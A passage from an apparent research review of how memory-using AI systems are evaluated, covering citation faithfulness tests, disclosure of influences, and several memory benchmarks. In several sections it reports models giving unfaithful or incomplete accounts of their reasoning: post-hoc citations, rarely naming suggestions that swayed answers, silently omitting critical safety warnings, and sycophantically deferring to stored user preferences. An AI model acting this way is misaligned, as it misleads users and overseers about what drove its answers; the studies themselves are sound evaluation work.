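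*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) uses the older names for these measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Sufficiency here means whether one model keeps its answer, even if that answer is wrong, so it is different from the sufficiency of a set of turns.

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes the same two differences from the logarithms of the probabilities, so that halving a probability counts the same whatever its starting value. For the first model above, the drop becomes 0.83 and the hold −0.05. *SelfCite* uses the sum of the two scores to choose among possible citations and to train a model. This raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 79.1 on questions about long documents. This F1 measures whether the cited sentences support the statements, so the gain shows better support but does not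 directly show greater faithfulness.

A model could also do well on both tests by citing the entire history. Removing the entire history would usually cause a large drop, and keeping it all would give a hold of exactly zero. Chuang and colleagues therefore rejected most citations longer than 384 tokens.

Researchers can't see the probabilities of many commercial models, so they rerun the model and count its answers instead. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a suggested answer influenced a model by asking the question four more times without the suggestion. If the model had originally given the suggested answer, the researchers called the suggestion influential when at most one rerun gave that answer, and non-influential when at least three did. They didn't score cases where exactly two did.

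Removing any text can change an answer, so the test also needs a control. *DocTrace* (2026) reports that hiding the parts of a long document that a system had cited changed its answer in 82.8% of cases, while hiding the same number of uncited parts changed it in 9.6%. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used repeated runs of the same prompt as its control. It removed one news article at a time from a forecasting model's input and compared the change in the forecast with the change in the model's written reasoning. Across 1,303 removals, the two were weakly related (rank correlation 0.215), so the reasoning was a poor guide to which articles had moved the forecast.

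Two papers make similar comparisons for conversational memory. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) asks each question with no history, then repeats it with the chat history or retrieved memories. *ConMem* (2026) compares answers with and without a stored memory and uses a model to judge whether the memory changed the answer. Both designs test whether remembered history influences an answer, but not whether the model's explanation names what influenced the answer.

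### Where these tests mislead

Redundant evidence can hide a turn's influence. Suppose Mira had repeated her complaint from turn 4.7 in turn 6.5. A model that relied on turn 4.7 might still answer "withdrawn" after a tester deleted that turn, because it could use turn 6.5 instead. The small drop would make a faithful citation look unfaithful. Deleting both turns would reveal the influence, but the tester would first have to know that one can substitute for the other. Some turns may also matter only in combination. Three cited turns form seven possible groups to delete, and each further turn roughly doubles that number.

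*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well deleting sources identifies where a claim came from. Deleting one source at a time gave scores between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes the weak result to models producing the same claim from another source or from memory.

This weakness can also bias a benchmark that uses removal to choose its questions. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark that keeps a question only if hiding parts of a page clearly identifies the evidence. The filter kept 68% of the questions whose answer appeared once in the document, but only 37% of those whose answer was repeated elsewhere. People repeat themselves in conversation, so a dialogue benchmark built this way would probably exclude many realistic cases.

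Removing evidence can also create a different problem. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) points out that it can leave the model with input unlike anything it saw in training or is likely to meet in use. If a tester deletes Mira's request in turn 4.7 but leaves the tutor's reply, the tutor seems to apologize for something nobody mentioned. The answer might then change because of this confusion rather than the lost evidence. Zhou, Sang and colleagues give conversation history as an example of information that is hard to remove without changing the task.

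For Mira, it would be better to replace turn 4.7 and the tutor's reply with a neutral exchange of similar length, or to rewrite the event as in her paired histories. The isolation test is harder to repair because three isolated messages are very different from seven tutoring sessions, and selecting those messages suggests that they matter.

A small drop when the cited turns are removed doesn't prove that the model ignored them. They may have strengthened an answer it would have given anyway. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that removal-based scores are easy to inflate, so a developer who trains a model on one such score should evaluate the model with a different one.

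### Citations attached after the answer

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that cite while writing from those that draft an answer first and add citations later. It compares how many statements have citations and whether the citations are correct, but not whether the model used the sources. Citations added after the draft cannot show what produced it. Citations made during writing can also fail to show what produced the answer, because the model may already know the answer and pick a source that matches. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

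The researchers tested for this by taking a short phrase from a model's answer, adding it to a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase, and running the question again. With Command R+, a model designed to cite its sources, the citation moved to the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant to the question and in 12% when it was random.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with a control. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the Ledger article was still there.

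With relevant but uncited passages, Khan and Bhuyan found that the citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and in 2.9% on a set based on web pages. These rates are far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found, but the two studies tested different models. Khan and Bhuyan also counted all answers, while Wallat and colleagues counted only those that repeated the original phrase.

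The researchers' control, which leaves out the planted words, matters most when the altered passage is one that the answer already cites for another sentence. With the planted words, the model cited such passages again in 79% to 90% of cases. Without them, the rate was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited. The 79% to 90% rate is therefore not strong evidence of post-rationalization by itself.

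Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None showed a clear improvement, though the experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't seem to make citations much more faithful, at least in models of this size.

A tester could add a few words from explanation A to the chemistry turn, 6.2, and see whether the model starts citing that turn. If it does, matching words can change which source the model cites. This wouldn't show that the original source was irrelevant, since the Ledger article may have produced the answer both times. Mira's cheerful "I'll do it myself!" in turn 3.6 could mislead the model in the same way without any editing.

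Uncited sources can also affect a model's output. In Faizan and Alharthi's *ProvenAI* (2026), a model correctly answered whether two people shared a nationality, and its citations matched the reference sources. Removing any one of seven uncited sources changed the output noticeably, while removing one of the cited sources had little effect. This is a single example from a small model, and the threshold for counting a source as influential was set so that roughly half would pass. The influence score also counts changes in wording, so some of the seven may have affected only how the model phrased its answer.

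These citation experiments all used retrieved passages, mostly from Wikipedia, and questions with factual answers, rather than dialogue histories. The results could be better or worse in Mira's case, because a model can't know her history from training, but it can guess her mood from her wording and then find turns that match the guess.

### Whether models disclose what influenced them

An explanation can also omit an influence. Zhou, Sang and colleagues gave eleven leading models trivia questions with a user's suggested answer. They told the models to end each reply by naming any information the answer depended on. When the suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models named it in only 1% to 31% of cases, including Claude Opus 5.5 at 10%.

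The other two credited suggestions more often. GPT-5 mini credited the suggestion in 71% of the cases where it was influential, but also in 65% of those where it wasn't. Balanced accuracy, the measure used here, averages the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it leaves out. For GPT-5 mini, this is (0.71 + 0.35)/2 = 0.53, barely above the 0.50 that a model would get by always or never crediting the suggestion. The best of the eleven, GPT-5.5, scored 0.66. Each suggestion came in the same prompt as its question, and the questions were not part of longer dialogues.

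*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on questions about everyday decisions while varying the saved memory about the user by a line or so. Adding "Prefers short, simple answers" made every model more likely to omit critical information, such as a carbon monoxide warning for someone with a generator. The share of answers with omissions rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of the answers with omissions didn't indicate that anything was missing.

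In another condition, the models wrote their own notes after a chat in which the user mentioned being anxious and bad with numbers and forms. Of the later answers on unrelated topics that left out critical information, 75% to 94% gave no sign that anything was missing. This condition is closer to a dialogue history, but the models still received short notes rather than the earlier conversation.

These figures only approximate the rate of undisclosed memory use. Some of the omissions would have happened without the added memory, as the 4% for Haiku shows. A model could also pass the test by giving any sign that its answer was incomplete, without mentioning the memory. Telling models to say when they had left out details reduced silent omissions to between 2% and 8% of answers, but did not restore most of the missing information.

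Training can improve disclosure. Zhou, Sang and colleagues trained four open models to credit a piece of information only when removing it would have changed the answer. This raised the models' balanced accuracy on user suggestions from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The training hardly helped with notes in the system prompt, the background text a model receives before the user's message, where Qwen3-8B went from 0.62 to 0.63. Cahyono's tests supplied memories through the system prompt, so the training might do little for systems that deliver stored history that way.

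## Why finding the evidence is not enough

A reader can have turns 2.4, 4.7 and 5.4 in front of it and still decide that Mira is confident. When an answer depends on the history, the reader needs the relevant turns, but having them doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If s is the share of questions for which sufficient evidence reaches the reader, then

accuracy = s · c₁ + (1 − s) · c₀,

where c₁ is the accuracy with sufficient evidence and c₀ the accuracy without it. Finding more of the evidence raises s. With a perfect search, s is 1 and accuracy equals c₁, so any errors that remain have another cause.

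If retrieving all the gold turns counts as sufficient evidence, Nemori finds sufficient evidence for 69% of LoCoMo questions (s = 0.69). It answers 90% of those correctly (c₁ = 0.90) and 45% of the rest (c₀ = 0.45), for an overall accuracy of 76%. A perfect search would raise accuracy to about 90%, assuming that the questions with missing evidence are no harder once the evidence is found. Imperfect search therefore accounts for about 14 points of lost accuracy on LoCoMo, and errors after the search account for about 10. The split can be quite different on benchmarks that require more than recalling a fact.

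### What the reader still has to do

Five things can go wrong after the search has returned Mira's three turns.

| Step | What it involves for Mira | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Telling evidence from distractors | Setting aside her cheerful "I'll do it myself!" in 3.6 | The repeated phrase suggests confidence |
| Combining turns | Reading 2.4, 4.7 and 5.4 together | The complaint about pity alone could come from a confident student |
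| Ordering them in time | Placing the pitying apology in 5.4 after her request in 4.7 | In reverse order, the tutor seems to have stopped when she asked |
| Attributing them to the right speaker | Noticing that the tutor, not Mira, said how hard things must be | Mira seems to want sympathy |
| Drawing the inference | Working out why someone with this history would decline politely | The reader lists the events correctly but takes "It's fine" literally |

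### Separating missing evidence from misused evidence

A gold-evidence run, like the top rung of A-MBER's ladder, estimates c₁. But it also removes the distractors, so it tests the reader under unusually clean conditions. Another method leaves the system unchanged and sorts its errors by whether the retrieved text was enough to answer the question.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed this method for questions about web pages and Wikipedia passages. A rater model reads the question and the retrieved text, without the reference answer, and decides whether the text supports a definite and plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to tell which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes enough if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with the human labels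 on 93% of 115 test cases, compared with 81% for checking whether the text contained the reference answer.

On Musique, a set of multi-step questions, the supplied passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. The larger models did well when the text was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The leading models still answered correctly in 35–62% of cases without sufficient text. Smaller models often failed even with sufficient text. These rates come from 2024 models and are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still separate results by whether the text was sufficient.

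Joren and colleagues count retrieved text as sufficient even if it supports a wrong answer, because a system in everyday use has no reference answer to check against. Suppose a user has moved house and the search returns only the old address. Under this definition, a rater would call the text sufficient and attribute the wrong answer to the model that read it, although the search missed the update. The definition should therefore be changed for conversational memory so that the rater knows the correct answer.

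*HoMe* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a system that automatically improves memory software, uses a more detailed version of the split. It attributes a failure to answering if the retrieved material contains the needed information, to retrieval if only the stored memory contains it, and to memory writing if neither does.

Neither method distinguishes a reader that misinterpreted clean evidence from one that received the evidence along with many distractors. Both methods count these cases as answering failures, although a more selective search might have prevented the second.

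### UTILMEM: long answers from scattered evidence

*UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) tests how well models use evidence that is spread over several sessions and mixed with look-alikes. The benchmark has 1,717 items in five areas: learning support, finance guidance, mental wellness, fitness coaching and document analysis. Each item requires a long answer, such as a study guide covering five AI assignments, or a financial plan that accounts for a disputed hospital bill, a future move and a choice of car.

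The histories start from real material, including student chats with an AI tutor, Reddit posts and company filings. Language models rewrote most of this material and extended it into conversations. Most items have three to seven evidence sessions, compared with a median of two in LongMemEval-S. The histories average about 120,000 tokens, roughly the same as in LongMemEval-S.

Qing and colleagues checked that each item needs its evidence by having a model answer it three times: with all the evidence sessions, with some removed at random, and with more removed, leaving about half. They kept the item only if two judge models both found that the answer got worse each time. Passing this filter shows that the answer depends on some of the sessions, but not that every session is necessary, because they tried only one sequence of removals per item. They also acknowledge that the filter favors questions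 rich in detail, which disadvantages memory systems that condense the history.

A language model read each evidence session and wrote distractors, which are conversations on other subjects that reuse 5 to 10 of the session's key words or phrases. For example, the distractor for a question about a runner's cramps and stomach trouble mentions a rover's "2.5-hour run", and the one for a question from a user who freezes in therapy is about a rescue dog that freezes at the vet. Sessions from the other four areas serve as weaker distractors.

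Grading starts from a reference answer, which the model writes from the evidence sessions alone and which scores 10 by definition. Two judge models check the tested answer for wrong facts, missing content, invented facts, a changed conclusion and speculation. They then give it a score from 1 to 10, in which strengths elsewhere cannot make up for one severe fault. Qing and colleagues also convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 100:

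normalized score = 100 × (score − 1)/9.

Plain embedding search over the original text did best, with a normalized score of 59, compared with 56 for A-Mem and 17 for Mem0. In one case, a student wanted a summary of their AI coursework, which included a data set on kidney disease and a regression exercise about slime. Mem0 returned notes on *Equation of a Slime*, a short story whose hero is a biochemist with kidney disease, and the model presented the story as part of the coursework.

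With embedding search, Qing and colleagues could see which sessions reached the reader. Scores rose with the share of evidence sessions retrieved. But even when the search returned at least 80% of those sessions, the mean score was only 6.4 to 7.9 out of 10, depending on the area. In mental wellness, which had the lowest mean, 53% of these answers scored 6 or less, which means they had lost something that matters to the user.

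The 80% recall threshold allows for some missing evidence, but not when an item has three or four evidence sessions, because missing even one lowers recall to 75% or less. The median number of evidence sessions is three in finance guidance, which has the highest mean score, and four in mental wellness, which has the lowest. Missing sessions therefore probably don't explain most of the low scores in mental wellness.

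In a more controlled experiment, the reader always received all the evidence sessions, shuffled with a varying number of distractors. The distractors were either similar to the evidence or from unrelated areas.

| Reader | Similar distractors needed to lose a quarter of the score | Normalized score with ten similar distractors | With ten unrelated distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.5 | 48.2 | 66.8 |
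| Qwen3-235B | 1.7 | 59.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.2 | 63.1 | 71.3 |

About two similar distractors lowered the score by a quarter. Most of the drop came before ten similar distractors, and going from ten to forty lowered scores by only another 1 to 6 points. Forty unrelated distractors also brought scores down to about 57–60, so for the two larger readers the difference between similar and unrelated material had almost disappeared.

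### How much of the gap is harmless difference?

A good financial plan can take many forms, but these scores compare every answer with a single reference, so an answer that is just as useful but different might lose points.

The judges' instructions partly guard against this. Facts that the evidence supports are acceptable even if the reference omits them, and an answer that differs only in wording can still score 10. But the instructions tell the judges to choose the lower score when in doubt. They also describe the tested answer as the product of a noisy context, which could encourage the judges to look for flaws.

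The baseline is a bigger problem. The score for zero distractors should come from a fresh answer based on the evidence alone. Instead, a judge model lightly reworded the reference answer, keeping its facts, structure and length, which almost guaranteed a score close to 100. Qing and colleagues did this because the answering model would have produced nearly the same text if run again on the same input. But adding even a harmless session could lead the model to organize its answer differently, and the drop in score from zero to two distractors includes any points lost that way.

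The comparison between similar and unrelated distractors is more reliable because the same judges score both sets of answers against the same references. With ten distractors, similar ones lower scores by 8 to 19 points more than unrelated ones do. Harmless differences should affect both sets about equally, so this extra loss is probably real. However, it makes up only 22% to 36% of the total loss with ten similar distractors, depending on the reader. The rest could come from the longer input, distraction by any extra material, or harmless differences, and the experiment can't separate these.

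A better baseline would average several answers that the model gives from the evidence alone, with the sessions in a different order each time. If that average were 9 instead of 10, the gap in mental wellness would shrink from 3.6 points to 2.6. Human grades of the final answers would also help, because people only checked items during development, when two graduate students reviewed 50 and approved at least 45. The two judges' scores were within one point of each other 83% of the time, but both judges are GPT models and could share a bias.

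Similar distractors therefore seem to do harm even when all the evidence is present, but the claim that two of them reduce quality by a quarter may be exaggerated.

If distractors cause many of the errors, a more selective search should help. Results from Xu and colleagues are consistent with this. Their system's changes to an existing memory program included limiting how many passages a single file can contribute and trimming retrieved passages to the lines that best match the question. On BEAM-1M, whose conversations average about a million tokens, the revised program raised the score from 0.650 to 0.704 and used 41% fewer tokens per question. On LongMemEval-S, the score rose from 0.888 to 0.916, but this is a difference of only seven answers out of 250.

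### EverMemBench: what gold evidence fixes

Group conversations make it harder to keep track of who said what. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced EverMemBench, which simulates a year of messages at a company with 170 employees. The benchmark has 2,400 questions and covers five projects, each with three group chats. The table shows accuracy in percent with the project's full history, then with gold evidence.

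| Question type | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-4-Scout | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 84 → 100 | 78 → 96 | 98 → 98 |
| Several steps | 2 → 98 | 0 → 37 | 27 → 88 |
| Length of time | 7 → 60 | 2 → 34 | 45 → 54 |
| Applying an unstated norm | 63 → 97 | 60 → 94 | 97 → 99 |
| Noticing a conflict with a rule | 25 → 87 | 44 → 91 | 98 → 98 |
| Applying an updated rule | 43 → 99 | 68 → 97 | 100 → 99 |

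To answer a multi-step question such as "Which task did the owner of Task A take on after finishing it?", a model has to identify the owner and then follow that person's work through different chats. Gemini-3-Flash scores 26.5% on such questions with the full history and 88.4% with gold evidence. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 26% as the accuracy with gold evidence.) The two stronger models can therefore combine messages and attribute them to the right people once the relevant ones have been isolated. Llama-4-Scout often can't, and Hu and colleagues report that it frequently refused to answer when the evidence looked fragmented.

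Accuracy also fell as the evidence was spread across more chats, from 54.5% for one chat to 33.6% for two and 19.7% for three. These averages cover all question types, so part of the decline may be because multi-step questions tend to involve more chats.

Gold evidence doesn't solve questions about time. For Gemini-3-Flash, it recovered only 17% of the points lost on these questions, compared with 84% on multi-step questions. In one example, the model must count the days between the start of a task and its archiving. The correct answer is 7, but a model that picks the wrong starting message gets 244. The gold excerpts also contain premature announcements that work was complete and messages about archiving from other speakers, so the model still has to work out which message marks each event before counting the days.

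The last three rows test whether a model recognizes when the past matters. All three models scored 87% to 99% when given the gold evidence, so Hu and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck. Gemini-3-Flash's other results support this. It scored 97% to 100% with the full history, but only 78% to 91% with four memory systems that gave it a small selection from that history.

However, the gold-evidence run removes much of what these questions are supposed to test. In one question, a customer will sign today in return for a 25% discount, and the user wants the contract drafted immediately. An earlier rule requires approval for such discounts. A model that receives this rule next to the request can hardly miss that it applies. The high scores show that models can apply a rule picked out for them, which is easier than remembering it unprompted.

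Some questions have no gold-evidence run. Writing in a colleague's style, for example, depends on habits that show up across hundreds of messages, so no short list of turns contains them. Gemini-3-Flash scored 67% on these questions with the full history and 35% to 39% with the memory systems.

### MemSyco-Bench: memories that should not decide the answer

A retrieved memory can be genuine and on topic but still be the wrong basis for an answer. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy, when the pressure comes from something the user said in an earlier conversation. The benchmark has five types of task.

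| Task type | What the user said earlier | Present request | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective fact | Associates Australia with Sydney | Name the capital | Canberra |
| Limited scope | Likes the cheapest way to travel | Plan a trip with tired parents and knee pain | A direct or accessible route |
| Memory against evidence | Prefers Model Atlas because it is familiar | Choose a model for finance reports, where the evidence favors Model Boreal | Model Boreal |
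| Changed preference | Disliked music theory, but now wants to study chords | Suggest learning material | Beginner's music theory |
| Personalization | Likes slow dramas with realistic characters | Recommend a film | A drama of that kind |

With Qwen3-8B as the reader, 61–62% of all errors by Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem came after the system had retrieved the needed memory. But the systems differed widely on questions that set memory against evidence. A-Mem always retrieved both, but the reader answered only 26% correctly. LightMem retrieved only the user's preference in 89% of these cases and got none of them right, which is a search failure.

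Competing memories seem to cause many of the wrong answers. On questions about changed preferences, the reader with Mem0 answered 53% correctly when it received only the new preference, but 26% when it also received the old one. The two groups contain different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. A controlled test would use the same questions with and without the old preference.

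Accuracy also depends heavily on how capable the reader model is. Xiang and colleagues gave several readers access to the same stored memories. With A-Mem, replacing Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy from 26% to 83% when memory and evidence conflicted, and from 24% to 73% on changed preferences. The 61–62% figure therefore partly reflects how a small model handles conflicting information, and it shouldn't be applied to memory systems in general.

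A simple warning helps with some tasks and hurts others. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash not to let preferences override facts, its accuracy with the full dialogue rose by 31.6 points on questions where memory conflicted with evidence. But its accuracy on personalization fell by 13 to 21 points, depending on the memory system. The model needs to judge when a preference should count, and a general warning isn't enough for that.

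MemSyco-Bench deliberately includes a tempting memory, so we would expect many errors after retrieval. Xiang and colleagues found the opposite on four existing benchmarks, including LongMemEval and LoCoMo. On those benchmarks, 47% to 66% of all answers were wrong with the evidence missing, while 6% to 14% were wrong even though the search had found the evidence. Fewer than a quarter of the errors therefore came after successful retrieval, so a developer who tested only on those benchmarks would conclude that memory is mainly a search problem.

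### KnowMe-Bench: facts improve more than interpretation

*KnowMe-Bench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether retrieval helps a model understand a person. Its histories are long literary narratives by Karl Ove Knausgård, Elena Ferrante and Marcel Proust rather than dialogues, with the events put back into chronological order. Its 2,580 questions range from simple facts to the reasons for someone's behavior.

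Embedding search raised scores on extracting facts by 6.5 to 8.8 points across four models. It added 3.2 to 4.3 points on questions about time, 1.0 to 2.7 on ordering events by criteria such as growing danger, and only 1.0 to 1.7 on motives and principles.

The way a system stores time also affected scores on time questions. Mem0, which updates facts about a person, lowered them by 1.6 to 3.1 points. Wu, Chen and colleagues suggest that it stores recollections as current facts, so that "I liked apples as a child" becomes a current preference. In that case, the reader's trouble with order starts in the memory it receives. MemOS, which keeps a chronological log, raised the same scores by 6.7 to 8.4 points.

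Most gains on interpretation were small, but A-Mem's were large. With Qwen3-32B as the reader, A-Mem raised the score for relating behavior to inner feelings from 14.3 to 55.7, and the score for motives and principles from 16.3 to 41.3. It also cut the score for ordering events from 40.5 to 16.5. A-Mem rewrites and links its notes, which may bring out themes but lose the order of events. However, Wu, Chen and colleagues tested A-Mem with only one reader.

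The small gains on motives may have arisen because the reader failed to interpret good evidence, or because the search missed the passages that reveal a motive, since those passages rarely resemble the question. There was no gold-evidence run to distinguish the two. Human experts scored 83.5 on the interpretive questions, but they could consult the full text. The model judge gave full marks only to answers that captured the core metaphors of the reference, so the objection about harmless differences also applies here.

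### Which tasks fail at which step

| Kind of task | Where it mostly fails | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts | Search | 96–100% with gold evidence in EverMemBench |
| Several steps across speakers | Search for strong readers; combining turns for weaker ones | 88% and 98% with gold evidence for two models, 37% for the third |
| Lengths of time and revised plans | Ordering events in time | 34–60% with gold evidence |
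| Applying an earlier rule | Finding the rule, or noticing that one is needed | 87–99% with gold evidence |
| Conflicting or outdated preferences | Deciding which memory should count, especially for small readers | 24–26% in MemSyco-Bench when A-Mem supplied memories to Qwen3-8B |
| Long plans and summaries | Telling evidence from distractors, then combining it | Lower scores with similar than with unrelated distractors in UTILMEM |
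| Motives and feelings | Probably inference, but search failure is possible | Small gains from retrieval in KnowMe-Bench |

Mira's case belongs mostly in the last row, where the evidence is weakest. A series of runs on the same item could locate the failure more precisely. The first run would give the reader only turns 2.4, 4.7 and 5.4, in order and with the speakers marked. If it still answers "confident", it has failed to combine the turns or to draw the inference. If it answers "withdrawn", the tester can add the cheerful turn 3.6, then remove the dates or the speakers' names, one change at a time, and see which change makes the answer wrong.

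## Deciding whether the past matters at all

Most of what Mira writes to her tutor needs no interpretation. If she asks for the unit of force, the answer is the newton. A tutor that also apologized for the missing practice sheet would misfire, that is, bring up the past when the reply didn't need it. An item like the one about her lab report can't reveal this habit, because anyone who includes it in a benchmark has already decided that the history matters.

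### What a question gives away

A model can tell from "What did you promise me before the test?" that it should look back and what to look for, but it can't tell either from "It's fine, I'll do it myself." *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) tests 497 memories with both direct questions, which usually identify the memory, and natural requests, which often don't. For 21–27% of the memories, memory systems could answer the direct question but didn't use the memory when the request needed it, compared with 11–16% for models with the full context. The memory systems' searches for the natural request didn't return 36% of the unused memories.

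Questions about the past can hide a failure to use memory, and a test made only of such questions can't detect a model that uses memory too often. Let π be the share of messages that need something from the past. A model that always brings in the past does so unnecessarily for a share 1 − π of messages. That share is zero if every test item needs the past, but 96.6% if π is 0.034.

Testing whether a model searches a user's history unnecessarily requires messages that call for no search. Adding unanswerable questions only partly meets this need. "How many fish are in my 30-gallon tank?" has no answer in the user's history, but it is still a question about the past, so a model is right to search before it declines to answer.

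### How often real messages need the past

*RealCompanion*, which appeared in October 2026, uses 27,218 messages from ten people's conversations with an AI companion app. They had used the app for 36 to 120 days and consented to the release of their conversations. The conversations are mostly greetings, accounts of the users' days and running jokes. A language model rewrote every message to protect the users' identities.

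The researchers then labeled, in five stages, what a good reply to each selected user message would need. Each label can be traced to particular messages. In one case, a user wrote that "julian is my exact standard."

1. A model identifies what the message refers to and where a record of it would be. Here, it decided that Julian was someone in the user's life whom the recent messages didn't explain.
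2. The procedure searches for matching records and checks them against the original messages. Eight stored claims matched, but four had no evidence from before this message and two failed the check. The two that remained were about the user's crush on Julian, and Julian's smile and hugs.
3. Fixed rules classify the item by the kind of context that is left, in this case a lasting fact about the user.
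4. A model writes a reference reply from the message, the recent thread and the remaining records.
5. A model checks that the evidence supports the reply. The researchers repair or withdraw items that fail.

In a random sample of 1,169 messages, 40 (3.4%, 95% interval 2.5% to 4.6%) needed something from outside the current thread. About 86% depended only on the current thread, and 10% depended on nothing earlier. For 25 of the 40, the preceding ten messages stated what the reply needed. Excluding these lowers the rate to 1.3%.

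The researchers consider 3.4% a lower bound because the later stages can remove evidence but never add it. That is true only if the procedure rarely flags messages that don't need history. If it wrongly flagged 1% of those messages, the errors would make up more than a quarter of the 3.4%.

The rate also leaves out cases like Mira's. The first stage looks for what a message refers to, and the "it" in "I'll do it myself" is the lab report, which the tutor has just mentioned, so the procedure would probably classify her message as depending only on the current thread. It would probably also miss the user with the broken ankle who asks how to relax at the weekend. The 3.4% is therefore closer to a measure of how often people refer back than of how often the past would change a good reply.

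Users of general assistants may differ from users of companion apps. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted messages from WildChat, a collection of real chats with assistants. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation, and 40% made a new request later in one. These figures describe single conversations, so they don't show how often an earlier session would have helped.

### How far back the evidence lies

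To study the rare cases, the researchers searched the remaining user messages and added 364 that needed memory, for a total of 404. The median distance back to the furthest message a reply needed was 2,157 messages, and the median distance to the nearest was 450. These distances mostly describe two people, whose long histories supplied 336 of the 404 cases. Five of the ten histories contain fewer than 450 messages. A context window of 128,000 tokens would have held all the recorded evidence in 45% of the cases.

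The five most recent messages included a needed one for 95.9% of all items with recorded evidence, but for only 2.2% of the 404 distant cases. A word search found a needed message for about 24% of all items with recorded evidence and about 25% of the distant cases.

The drop from 95.9% to 2.2% partly reflects a change in what counts as success. The first figure covers 1,477 items, of which 1,073 need only the current thread and 404 need more distant messages. To reach 95.9%, the recent messages must have counted as a success on at least 343 of those 404. That is possible only if the overall score accepts any message that the reply draws on, including recent ones, while the 2.2% figure requires a distant one. A system could therefore score almost perfectly overall but hardly ever find the old evidence.

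### Can a model tell when to look back?

The researchers gave a model each message along with the three before it and asked whether the reply needed memory. They scored the model by how often it ranked a case that needs the past above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.53 in their main comparison, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.57.

The same detector scored 0.60 against the labels it was supposed to predict. At its chosen threshold, it flagged 6 of the 40 messages that needed memory and raised 40 false alarms. Flagging 46 of the sampled messages at random would have caught one or two, so the detector picked up some signal. It would still be useless in practice, because it missed 85% of the cases and most of its alarms were false.

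Written questions about the same users were easier to sort than real messages. The strength of the best word match separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a score of 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the real messages. The tasks differ, but the result fits the idea that a written question shares more words with its evidence than a real message does.

A separate experiment tested whether replies bring up the past at the right times. Gemini 3 Flash answered the same messages with different context, and a model judge recorded whether each reply mentioned a past detail that wasn't in the message. The table gives the percentage of replies that mentioned one.

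| Context besides the message | Nothing earlier needed (120 messages) | Memory needed (404 messages) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three preceding messages | 46.7 | 34.7 | −12.0 |
| Recorded evidence | 29.2 | 69.8 | +40.6 |
| Ten messages from word search, headed "retrieved memories" | 60.8 | 62.4 | +1.6 |
| The same ten under a neutral heading | 50.8 | 48.5 | −2.3 |
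| Ten preceding messages | 54.2 | 47.5 | −6.7 |

A model that sees no history has almost nothing to bring up, so the zero in the first row doesn't show good judgment. With context, misfires rose to between 29.2% and 60.8%. The main text of *RealCompanion* describes the ten messages used in the 60.8% case as supplied without regard to the user's message, but according to its appendix, BM25 chose them for the words they shared with that message.

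The misfire rate may have halved to 29.2% because 56 of the 120 messages had no recorded evidence, so the model read only the message, as in the first row. If it never misfired on these, all 35 misfires came from the other 64 messages, a rate of 55%. The lower average would then come from giving the model no history rather than from selecting it carefully.

Some of these misfires may also be harmless. A reply that picks up a detail from two messages earlier counts as a misfire, although people often do this in conversation.

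Changing the heading from "earlier messages from this chat" to "retrieved memories" raised mentions of the past by 10 points when no memory was needed and by 14 when it was. Among 434 messages that opened a new session, the rise was 11 points. The researchers attribute this to the label, but part of the effect could come from the order of the messages, because the "retrieved memories" version listed them by match score and the neutral version listed them by time.

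Other evidence also suggests that the way memories are presented matters. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models the same user memories grouped by area of life instead of in one long list. Across seven models, their best format reduced the leakage of memories into unrelated topics by 8.8% on average.

### Why most of the average gain had nothing to do with memory

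The judge also scored how well each reply matched the reference, from 0 to 2. Replacing the three preceding messages with the recorded evidence raised the score by 0.108 on the random sample. It would be natural to call this the value of memory, but the average combines two gains:

average gain = π · g₁ + (1 − π) · g₀,

where g₁ is the gain on messages that need memory and g₀ the gain on those that don't. The researchers measured g₁ = 0.125 and g₀ = 0.107, with π = 0.034. Per 1,000 messages, the 34 that need memory contribute about 4 points and the other 966 about 103. So 96% of the total gain comes from messages that needed no memory.

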